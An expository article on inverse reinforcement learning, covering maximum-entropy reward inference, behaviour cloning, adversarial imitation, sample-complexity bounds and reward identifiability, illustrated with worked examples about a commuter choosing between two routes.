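# Learning Readable Reward Functions from Few Demonstrations to Model User Behaviour

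## Inferring what someone values from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what someone values from a record of their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score for how desirable it is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and works out the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, and researchers have since applied IRL to taxi drivers, walking robots and readers of serial fiction.

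Researchers infer reward functions from behaviour because people find them very hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the curb, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving must state exactly how much weight each of these gets relative to the others. Demonstrating driving is much easier than writing such a function. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write one with any confidence. They reported that engineers often adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right.

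If the learned reward is a short sum of named quantities, such as minutes and turns, a person can read it, dispute it and change it. A neural network may fit the behaviour as well or better, but nobody can do the same with it.

### Situations, actions and features

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations (called states), a set of actions, the probabilities of ending up in each state after taking a given action in a given state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. For a driver, the state might be the current stretch of road and the action a turn at the next junction. Many versions also include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

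A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. A demonstration, also called a trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task. The demonstrator need not be perfect. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the demonstrator tries to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

Features are measurable properties of a state: the minutes it takes to drive a stretch of road, say, or whether the car is in the middle lane. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is a list with one weight for each feature, the linear reward is

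R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … 

Each weight gives the direction and the strength with which its feature counts. A negative weight is a cost.

Because this reward is a sum, the reward of a whole trip depends only on its feature totals, such as total minutes and total turns, and not on the order of events. Abbeel and Ng called the average feature totals that a policy collects its feature expectations, and showed that the policy's value is the weighted sum of these. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are a distance ε apart and the weight vector has length at most 1, their values differ by at most ε. So a method can compare a learner with a demonstrator by comparing their feature expectations, without knowing the true weights.

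### The maximum-entropy model

Real people are inconsistent. A driver who prefers one route still takes the other now and then, and a model in which everyone always picks the best option cannot account for that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model in which better paths are more likely and worse ones remain possible:

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

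Here Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy. The model must reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations. A real road network has a huge number of routes and only a couple of dozen features, so countless distributions over routes meet this requirement, and many of them favour particular routes without support from the data. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out one that still matches the totals. That distribution has the exponential form, and its weights are the reward weights.

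For example, suppose a driver can take one of two routes to work. Route A takes 10 minutes and has 4 turns, while route B takes 12 minutes and has 1 turn. The fitting starts with a guess of −0.5 for both weights, so each minute and each turn lowers the reward by 0.5. Route A then has a reward of −0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = −7, and route B has −0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 1 = −6.5. The probability of choosing B depends only on the difference of 0.5, and is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%.

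The driver's record, however, shows route B on 4 trips out of 5. To improve the guess, the method looks for weights that make the recorded trips more probable. The logarithm of a trip's probability is its reward minus log Z. When a weight rises slightly, the reward changes in proportion to the trip's own total of that feature, and log Z changes in proportion to the average total that the model predicts over all routes. Averaged over the demonstrations, the slope for each weight is therefore

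observed feature total − predicted feature total

The driver's trips average 1.6 turns and 11.6 minutes, while the model predicts 2.13 turns and 11.24 minutes. One step along this slope, with a step size of 0.1, gives the following.

| Feature | Observed | Predicted | Gap | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 11.6 | 11.24 | +0.36 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| Turns | 1.6 | 2.13 | −0.53 | −0.50 | −0.55 |

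The driver makes fewer turns than the model predicted, so the penalty per turn rises. The driver also spends more minutes travelling than predicted, so the penalty per minute falls. With the new weights, the probability of route B rises from 62% to 67%, and further steps would bring it closer to the recorded 80%. The fitting problem is convex for settings without chance events, as Ziebart and colleagues note, so the steps cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

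Before the update, one turn counted as much as one minute. Now it counts as much as 1.2 minutes. Ziebart and colleagues, who developed the model to study taxi drivers' routes, stated their weights in this way, as seconds per turn and per mile of each type of road. Larger weights describe a more consistent driver. Doubling both of the original weights would still make one turn count as much as one minute, but it would raise the probability of B from 62% to 73%.

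With only two routes, the predicted totals are easy to calculate directly. A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues used a two-pass calculation. The first pass works backwards from the destination. At every junction, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue and uses these sums to find the probability of each action. The second pass starts from the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate how often the driver is expected to cross each stretch of road. Multiplying these frequencies by the features of each stretch and adding up the results gives the predicted totals. The method then updates the weights and repeats both passes.

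Some earlier methods applied the exponential rule to each action separately, according to the value of the best route that follows it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first stretch. At the first junction the driver has two equally good options, so the action-by-action model assigns 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. The maximum-entropy model assigns a third to each. An analyst who used the action-by-action model could mistake the layout of the streets for a preference of the driver.

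The formula must be changed when chance affects what happens after an action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the original version includes the world's randomness in the entropy, which biases the model towards risky choices. A later version, maximum causal entropy, includes only the randomness of the person's own choices. It is almost the same as dynamic discrete choice, a model economists were already using to infer preferences from sequences of decisions.

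### Learning without named features

In end-to-end learning, an algorithm learns everything together from the raw record of states and actions, without a list of features. It can either copy the behaviour without producing a reward or learn a reward in the form of a neural network.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy a demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as reducing imitation to supervised prediction. The input is the state, the correct answer is the demonstrator's action, and training looks for the policy that makes the fewest or least serious mistakes. It would do very well on the two-route example, since it could record that the driver takes B 80% of the time. Its known weakness is drift, in which a small mistake puts the learner in a state the demonstrator never visited, where another mistake is more likely. In older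 theory, the resulting loss could grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues showed that it grows at most in proportion to the length when the demonstrator's policy is deterministic, the same function governs every step, the learner's candidates include that function, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the correct action a low probability. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse.

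Adversarial imitation copies the demonstrator's behaviour as a whole instead of one action at a time. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the standard method, GAIL, which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The policy acts in the environment and learns, by reinforcement learning, to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. This pushes the learner to visit the same states and take the same actions as often as the demonstrator does. The discriminator's scores guide the policy during training, but they do not provide a reward function that can be kept afterwards. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that a perfectly trained discriminator outputs 0.5 for every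 state and action, because the learner's behaviour has become indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count GAIL as a full IRL method.

Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that a reward does come out. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), computes a score f for each step from state s to the next state s′:

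f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator then outputs exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action taken. Both g and h are neural networks, and γ is the discount factor. g is meant to represent the reward, while h absorbs the part of the score that reflects only how promising a state is in the training environment. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant under the restrictive conditions that there are no chance events and the true reward depends only on the state. The reward AIRL learns can therefore be used to train a new policy in a different environment, but it is still a neural network whose weights do not correspond to quantities such as minutes or turns.

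Ho and Ermon make a serious case for giving up named features. They argue that linear rewards are often too restrictive unless someone designs the features very carefully. If no combination of the features explains what the demonstrator does, a policy built on them will not reproduce it. Abbeel and Ng had earlier given a milder assessment, in which a true reward that departs a little from any weighted sum of the features makes the learner fall short of the expert in proportion to that departure. The two positions are compatible, since a nearly complete list of features lowers performance only slightly, while one that misses something important can lower it a lot. Neither result gives a way to tell beforehand which kind of list one has.

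### Reasons for wanting a reward one can read

A reward is readable if a person can name its parts and trace its score back to them. The most direct use of a readable reward like the two-route driver's is to see what the driver cares about. The driver can confirm or deny the statement "A turn is worth 1.2 minutes to you". A cloned policy only predicts that the driver will probably take route B, which the driver already knew.

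Inferred values can also predict choices in situations that the record does not contain. Suppose the city opens a route C, which takes 11 minutes and has 2 turns. A table of past choices between A and B has no entry for C, but with the weights from the table, the maximum-entropy model predicts 42% of trips on B, 38% on C and 20% on A. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection and can fail at intersections the expert never visited, whereas one that infers a reward may learn to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can look for anywhere. Economists rely on this kind of prediction when a government considers a policy with no precedent. Rawat and Rust describe a study of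 Denmark's high tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. The researchers inferred what car buyers valued and then computed how buyers would behave under other tax rates.

People need to be able to read a reward to find its errors, but not to make predictions with it, since a neural-network reward can also score route C. If the driver takes route B to drop a child at school, a model with no feature for schools will attribute the whole preference to turns. Someone who knows the driver can see that the weight on turns is implausible and ask what is missing. A neural network with the same mistake would predict equally well on these two routes, so the mistake would probably go unnoticed until the school holidays, when the driver no longer has that reason to take route B.

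The same property also lets people edit a reward function. If a passenger gets carsick, the driver can double the penalty for a turn and immediately request a new route. With a cloned policy, the driver would have to record new, gentler trips and retrain it.

How much data a method needs depends partly on whether it already has the right features. If we know that minutes and turns are what matter, a handful of trips might be enough to estimate a reward with two weights. Discovering those features from the trips alone could take many more. The weights in a readable reward may also be wrong, since many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

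### The claim that rewards are succinct and transferable

Much of this work builds on Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function, not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Abbeel and Ng wrote that the entire field of reinforcement learning rests on this presupposition. Ng and Russell also made the claim more cautiously, in a passage that Rawat and Rust cite, saying that the reward "often" gives a much more parsimonious description of behaviour.

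The idea is plausible because a policy for navigating a city needs an instruction for every junction, and roadworks can make many of those instructions wrong. A reward function with two weights, one for travel time and one for turns, stays the same, and a planner can use it to find new routes.

However, a reward produces behaviour only together with a model of the environment and a planning method, and these may be neither short nor easy to transfer. Some of the succinctness also comes from how the reward is inferred. As The Gradient explains, Ng and Russell penalised the size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero, so their method favours simple rewards. Some behaviour has no short reward in the given states. For example, a driver who alternates strictly between routes A and B follows a simple rule, but no reward on roads and turns can single out this behaviour unless the state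 also records which route the driver took yesterday.

The claim is best treated as a premise. Researchers can test it by learning a reward in one environment, changing the environment, and checking whether the reward still produces sensible behaviour.

### Describing a user and acting for one

Ng and Russell named two uses for an inferred reward, which people often confuse. It can show what a person or an animal is trying to achieve, or it can help give a machine a skill that a person has demonstrated. Ramachandran and Amir make the same distinction in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Sometimes knowledge of the reward is the goal, as when one wants to learn someone's preferences, and sometimes it is a step towards a policy.

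Imitating someone and describing what they value have different standards of success. For a machine that has to act, good performance is enough. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns policies whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, which guarantees that they perform nearly as well as the expert, though Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never find the expert's true reward. Ho and Ermon questioned why a method should spend computation on learning a reward at all if the goal is to act like the expert and researchers judge IRL methods by the resulting actions. This is a strong objection for pure imitation, and they developed GAIL in response. It does not apply when the aim is to describe someone, because the reward is then the intended result, and even a policy that performs perfectly does not show what the person values.

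The two-route driver shows how much the aims can differ. A description of this driver should say that B comes up on 4 trips in 5, and it should correctly estimate how much a turn counts against a route. Acting for the driver is easier in one respect, since a navigation system can use any weights that rank B above A. But the system, unlike the description, must either send the driver down route A one morning in five, to match the record, or treat those trips as lapses and choose B every time.

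## How many demonstrations are enough in theory

A driver's recorded trips cover only a small part of a city. Learning the driver's habits separately at each junction would require trips through every junction. Learning a reward based on travel time and the number of turns requires far fewer trips, because a trip through one district helps to estimate weights that apply in all the others.

Abbeel and Ng used this idea to prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed that does not depend on the number of states. Policies with similar feature expectations earn similar rewards, so a learner that knows how its environment works only has to estimate k averages, one per feature, from the feature totals of the recorded trajectories.

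### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and bound

The algorithm searches for behaviour with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's. It starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is no more than ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, and add it to the collection.

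When the algorithm stops, there are no weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy in the collection by more than ε. A designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can draw a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of rounds to the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

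Their second theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of trajectories, k the number of features, and γ the discount factor. ε is the largest acceptable shortfall in total discounted reward, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and the logarithm is natural. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1−γ).

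The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true average, using only the range of the values. Each feature total, multiplied by 1−γ, lies between 0 and 1. The probability that its average over m trajectories is off by more than τ is therefore at most 2exp(−2τ²m), and the probability that any of the k averages is off by that much is at most k times this bound. Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for this sampling error and half for stopping the search early. If each feature expectation is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, the whole list is within ε/2. Setting τ to (1−γ)ε/(2√k) and the failure probability to δ, then solving for m, gives the formula.

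With ten features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the largest possible total reward is 10, so the learner may fall short by a tenth of it. The first factor is 20/0.01 = 2,000 and the logarithm of 400 is about 6, which gives roughly 12,000 trajectories. Halving ε raises this to 48,000. Reducing the risk of failure tenfold instead raises the 12,000 only to 16,600.

### Why far fewer can work

Abbeel and Ng themselves taught a simulated car each driving style from a single two-minute drive. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for every environment, demonstrator and choice of weights. Fewer may be enough in a particular case.

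Hoeffding's inequality allows for a demonstrator whose feature totals swing between the two extremes from one trajectory to the next. Most commuters vary much less, and Bernstein's inequality takes this into account by also using the variance. If the rescaled totals in the example have a standard deviation of 0.05, it lowers the number of trajectories needed from 12,000 to about 370.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how loose such guarantees are. They generated 200 small grid worlds with eight types of terrain and random true weights, and computed upper limits on how much a learned policy could lose. After one demonstration, a Hoeffding-style limit averaged 142.6, although no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. Their own limit averaged 0.94 and held in 98% of the grids. The Hoeffding-style limit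 would need 23,146 demonstrations to get that low.

They obtained the tighter limit by considering only plausible rewards. Their method samples rewards in proportion to how well they explain the demonstrator's actions, computes the policy's loss under each, and reports a value that the loss rarely exceeds. Unlike feature averages, this takes into account which actions the demonstrator could have taken but did not. In a driving simulation, they ranked three policies after one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes. A worst-case limit computed from feature averages ranked the only collision-free policy last, behind one that deliberately hit cars. The collision-free policy kept to the right lane, so its use of lanes differed most from the demonstration. The limit based on plausible rewards ranked all three correctly.

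This approach depends on correctly assuming how reliable the demonstrator is. When a fifth of the demonstrator's steps were random but the method assumed near-perfect choices, its limits were often too low.

### Long lists of features

In Abbeel and Ng's bound, ten times as many features require more than ten times as many demonstrations. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound in which k appears only inside the logarithm. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the error in the total reward cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature, and adding features does not require estimating each one more precisely. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With the example's values of γ, δ and ε, and no other sources of error, the two bounds give the following numbers of trajectories.

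| Features | Bound with k as a factor | Bound with k only in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 14,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,120,000 | 19,100 |

Ziebart and colleagues likewise note that bounds on the error in the maximum-entropy model's feature averages depend only on the logarithm of the number of features, whereas margin-based methods and action-by-action models rely on techniques that scale linearly with that number. If each feature total lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with 20 demonstrations and 95% confidence places every average within 0.39 of its true value for ten features and within 0.51 for a thousand. Both margins are wide, but having a hundred times as many features widens the margin by only about a third.

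An analyst can also build the uncertainty into the fitting. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire (2006) on maximum-entropy models whose feature averages are known only to within some margin. Fitting such a model is equivalent to ordinary fitting with L1 regularisation, which penalises each weight in proportion to its size. The penalty is larger for features whose averages are more uncertain. A weight stays at exactly zero unless the gap between the feature's observed and predicted averages is larger than the penalty. Suppose we add bridges to the driver's features, and the recorded trips cross 0.3 more bridges on average than the model predicts. If the average is uncertain by 0.5 because there are so few trips, bridges get no weight.

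The penalty therefore protects against noise and shortens the list a person has to read. However, a weight of zero may only mean that the record is too small to reveal a preference.

### Conditions on the guarantee

More demonstrations cannot make up for a missing feature. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error that the best weighted sum of the features makes in any state, so a state that the demonstrator rarely visits can spoil it even if that state makes little difference in practice. In Syed and Schapire's version, the allowance for this error is twice its size divided by 1−γ, so with γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 in a single state uses up the example's whole tolerance of 1.

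The bound also depends on the number of states if the learner does not know how the environment works. Syed and Schapire sketch a method that learns this from the demonstrations, but the number of trajectories in their bound grows with at least the cube of the number of states. A learner can practise in the environment instead. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, proved that in the worst case the amount of practice must grow in proportion to k/((1−γ)²ε²), even if the learner knows the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly.

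The theorem guarantees the learner's performance, but not that it recovers the true weights. In a simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the weights in each round are the demonstrator's feature expectations minus those of the learner's current mixture of policies. If the learner already matches the driver on minutes but not on turns, all the weight goes on turns, even if the driver cares more about minutes. Because these weights measure what the learner still gets wrong, they can't be read as the driver's values. Matching also reproduces the demonstrator's faults since, as Syed and Schapire point out, the learner's performance stays close to the demonstrator's even when the demonstrator does badly.

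### Copying actions instead

Behaviour cloning needs neither features nor a model of the environment, but it is prone to drift, in which one mistake leads to others. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the older bound on mistakes, which grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone makes one mistake per 1,000 steps in the states the demonstrator visits, and the task takes 100 steps. Without drift, the clone would average 0.1 mistakes per run. With drift, a mistake at any of the 100 steps can lead to mistakes at every remaining step, so the bound on the average is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes per run.

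Foster and colleagues avoided the square by treating a whole trajectory as one observation. Minimising the logarithmic loss over all steps means choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most probable. Their proof then uses the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere along a trajectory. This probability is the same whether one follows the clone's path or the demonstrator's, since the paths coincide until the first disagreement. A disagreement costs at most R, the largest possible total reward. For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the N candidates, the shortfall is at most

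8R · log(2N/δ) / m

The length of the task matters only through R and N. If every step can earn up to one unit of reward, R grows in proportion to the length. If the clone also has to learn a separate rule for each step, log N does too, and the dependence on length is quadratic again.

The number of candidate policies depends heavily on whether the clone has features. Suppose a clone without features has to learn one of three actions at each of 100 junctions, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ possible policies. With R = 10 and the same tolerance and confidence as before, the bound gives about 9,100 trajectories. For 10,000 junctions it gives 880,000, while Abbeel and Ng's figure for ten features stays at 12,000. But Foster and colleagues also showed that if k features determine the probabilities of the clone's actions, the shortfall is roughly proportional to Rk/m, whatever the number of states. A short list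 of features therefore also reduces the data needed for cloning, even without learning a reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that IRL is preferable when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to describe directly, and that cloning is preferable when the reverse is true. Navigation suits IRL because the minutes and turns on a road are easy to list, while a policy has to account for how many minutes and turns will follow each option, which depends on the rest of the map and the destination.

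Cloning has an advantage in precision when the demonstrator is deterministic. Halving the acceptable shortfall doubles the number of demonstrations in Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning but quadruples it in Abbeel and Ng's bound. Moulin and colleagues proved that this quadrupling is unavoidable in the worst case for a learner given only the features of the demonstrator's behaviour, whereas cloning also uses the actions.

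People rarely behave deterministically, though, and the two-route driver does not. Foster and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator's choices vary and every step can earn reward, the number of trajectories any imitation method needs grows, in the worst case, with the square of the task's length. Fewer trajectories are needed when the demonstrator varies only between options of nearly equal value, because picking the wrong one then loses little reward.

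In some settings, also, a clone cannot approximate the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories well, however much data it has. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that cloning errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. Because IRL plans with knowledge of the environment, it avoids this if the true reward is among its candidates and the learner can estimate the demonstrator's average rewards accurately.

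### Estimating the weights themselves

Describing a user requires accurate reward weights as well as good performance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that in a maximum-entropy model with a linear reward, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of demonstrations. Their error measure gives more weight to errors that affect behaviour more. They assume that every change in the reward weights affects behaviour, which is often false because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

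If there are no chance events and the demonstrator chooses as the model assumes, the error is proportional to k/m, and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. But the constant in the lower bound is only about 0.00014, so the bound establishes the rate without giving a useful minimum number of demonstrations.

Standard large-sample theory gives a more practical figure under the same conditions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned distributions over trajectories, a measure of how much they differ, averages about k/(2m) for k features and m demonstrations. For ten features and 250 demonstrations this is 0.02, small enough to keep the average shortfall within a tenth of the range of possible returns. This result holds on average, not with a 95% guarantee, and it assumes a specific model of how the person chooses, whereas Abbeel and Ng's 12,000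 trajectories suffice for any demonstrator. Chance events would raise the number of demonstrations needed, since they add noise to the observed feature totals.

Finding every reward that fits the behaviour takes much more data. *Reward Compatibility* shows that the number of samples must then grow with the number of states, even when a short list of features describes the problem and the demonstrator is deterministic.

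 The proof in *Reward Compatibility* (2025) applies even to a learner that may ask what the demonstrator would do in any state it chooses.

Demonstrations from different people can narrow the set of fitting rewards faster than repeated ones from the same person. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) studied several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best behaviour. Each person's behaviour rules out the rewards under which it would fall short by more than that limit. A newcomer is certain to narrow the set if their limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already covered. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the newcomer spends a tenth of their time on new ones, the limit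 must be below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. They also proved that imperfect demonstrators can together identify the rewards that fit optimal behaviour if their behaviour is varied enough. The theory takes each person's long-run behaviour as given, so it does not cover how many trajectories are needed to measure it.

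## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

Different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited demonstrations may not identify the right one. This problem, known as reward ambiguity, does little harm to imitation but matters a great deal when someone reads the weights as a description of a person. Rawat and Rust count it among the basic problems that economists share with IRL researchers.

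### Rewards that fit equally well

If we assume only that the demonstrator behaves optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because every route has the same total reward and is therefore optimal. The maximum-entropy model rules out this reward for the two-route driver, because a zero reward would make both routes equally likely and the driver takes B on 80% of trips.

The scale of the weights is ambiguous too. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which route is best, only how consistently the driver takes it. A driver with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can produce the same record as one with mild preferences who chooses carefully, so an analyst can infer something about scale from the 80% only if they already know how erratic the driver is.

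Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with zero for the state that ends the task. Shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds the Φ of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. With the discount factor γ included, these terms cancel over a complete trajectory except for −Φ of the starting state, which the driver's actions cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

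Suppose route B crosses a bridge halfway, Φ is 3 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting. Shaping then adds 3 to the reward for the stretch before the bridge and subtracts 3 from the reward for the stretch after it. The total for the trip stays the same, and so does the driver's behaviour. But someone who looked at the rewards road by road would conclude that the driver likes the first half of route B and dislikes the second. AIRL includes the network h to absorb terms like these.

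A short list of features blocks most shaping, since no weights on minutes and turns can produce a bonus before the bridge and an equal penalty after it. Some shaping is still possible, for example if the list includes the net distance travelled towards work. That feature has the same total on every route, so it can have any weight without changing which route is best. A reader could easily mistake a large weight on it for eagerness to get to work.

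### Four readings of one commute

The two-route driver's record is ambiguous even with only two features. Route B takes 2 more minutes than route A and has 3 fewer turns. For the maximum-entropy model to give B 80% of the trips, B's reward must exceed A's by log 4, or 1.386:

−2 · (minute cost) + 3 · (turn cost) = 1.386

The driver's observed behaviour gives one equation with two unknowns, the weights on minutes and turns, so every pair of weights along a line fits perfectly. Suppose the driver must now choose between a 10-minute route with 2 turns and a 15-minute route with 1 turn. Four points on that line give very different predictions of the driver's choice.

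| How an analyst might arrive at the costs | Minute cost | Turn cost | Trips on B instead of A | Trips on the 15-minute route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that a minute costs 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.795 | 80% | 15% |
| Start the fitting with both costs at 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 80% | 25% |
| Add a very light L1 penalty | 0 | 0.462 | 80% | 61% |
| Start the fitting with both costs at zero | −0.21 | 0.32 | 80% | 80% |

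The step-by-step fitting from the earlier example does not reveal this, because it stops at the point on the line nearest to where it started. Starting from zero gives the reward of a driver who enjoys longer trips, while using the L1 penalty gives that of a driver who doesn't care about time. More trips between A and B would make the 80% more precise but would not move the answer along the line.

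Observing one more kind of choice is enough to determine both costs. If the driver takes the 15-minute route on 1 trip in 5, then −5 · (minute cost) + (turn cost) = −1.386. The two lines cross at a minute cost of 0.43 and a turn cost of 0.75, so avoiding a turn is worth 1.75 minutes to the driver.

However, the new choice has to pose a different trade-off between minutes and turns. A pair of routes that differ by 4 minutes and 6 turns would only double both differences in the first pair, so every pair of costs on the line would predict the same 94% chance of choosing the route with fewer turns. A pair that differs by 4 minutes and 5 turns would determine the costs in principle. But it is so similar to the first pair that a given error in the recorded log-odds would shift the estimated minute cost 6.5 times as far as it would with the 15-minute route.

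### What one environment can settle

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains in general when an analyst knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. They considered a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model, and a reward that may differ for every state and action. All the rewards that fit have the form

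R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state)

where π is the policy, λ the strength of the bonus for randomness, and v any function that gives each state a number. For every choice of v, there is exactly one reward that fits, and v is then the total future value of each state under that reward. The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for what it pays now or for where it leads, and the policy combines the two.

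Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 100 junctions and 3 actions at each, the reward has 300 unknown numbers. The policy's action probabilities at each junction add up to 1, so only 200 of them are independent, which leaves the reward with 100 degrees of freedom.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that a perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes makes worse choices, and makes them less often the worse they are. Optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best, while the imperfect demonstrator's choice frequencies also show how much worse the other actions are. Even then, if the reward depends on the outcome of an action, behaviour reveals only the average reward over outcomes. For example, if a bridge jams half the time and a driver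 is indifferent to the bridge, a reward of zero for crossing it fits the driver's behaviour. A reward of +10 for a jam and −10 for a clear run fits equally well, because it also averages zero.

This does no harm as long as the bridge keeps jamming half the time. In a city where it always jams, a driver following the learned reward would take the bridge for the +10. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a reward can be arbitrarily wrong about every action whose consequences differ between the two environments. Their proof requires rewards that depend on outcomes, so it does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Those rewards still have the free numbers v(s), which can also change the best policy when the environment changes.

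A single environment can be enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues proved that when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, such a reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if the same earlier state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The condition fails for a courier who always alternates between depots and customers. A bonus for depots and a suitable penalty for customers cancel out, so the courier behaves the same with or without them.

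### Learning from a second environment

Observing the same person in a second environment gives a second set of equations. Each environment has its own unknown values v, but the reward must be the same in both. Cao and colleagues showed that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics, meaning how actions lead to new states, differ enough. Observing two people with the same reward but different discount factors can also do this.

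*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether behaviour in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant. Each environment gives a formula for the reward, and setting the two formulas equal produces one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknowns per state. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if these equations leave just one number undetermined, which means their matrix has rank one less than twice the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held on a grid of 100 cells where 40% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell in one environment and 20% in the other.

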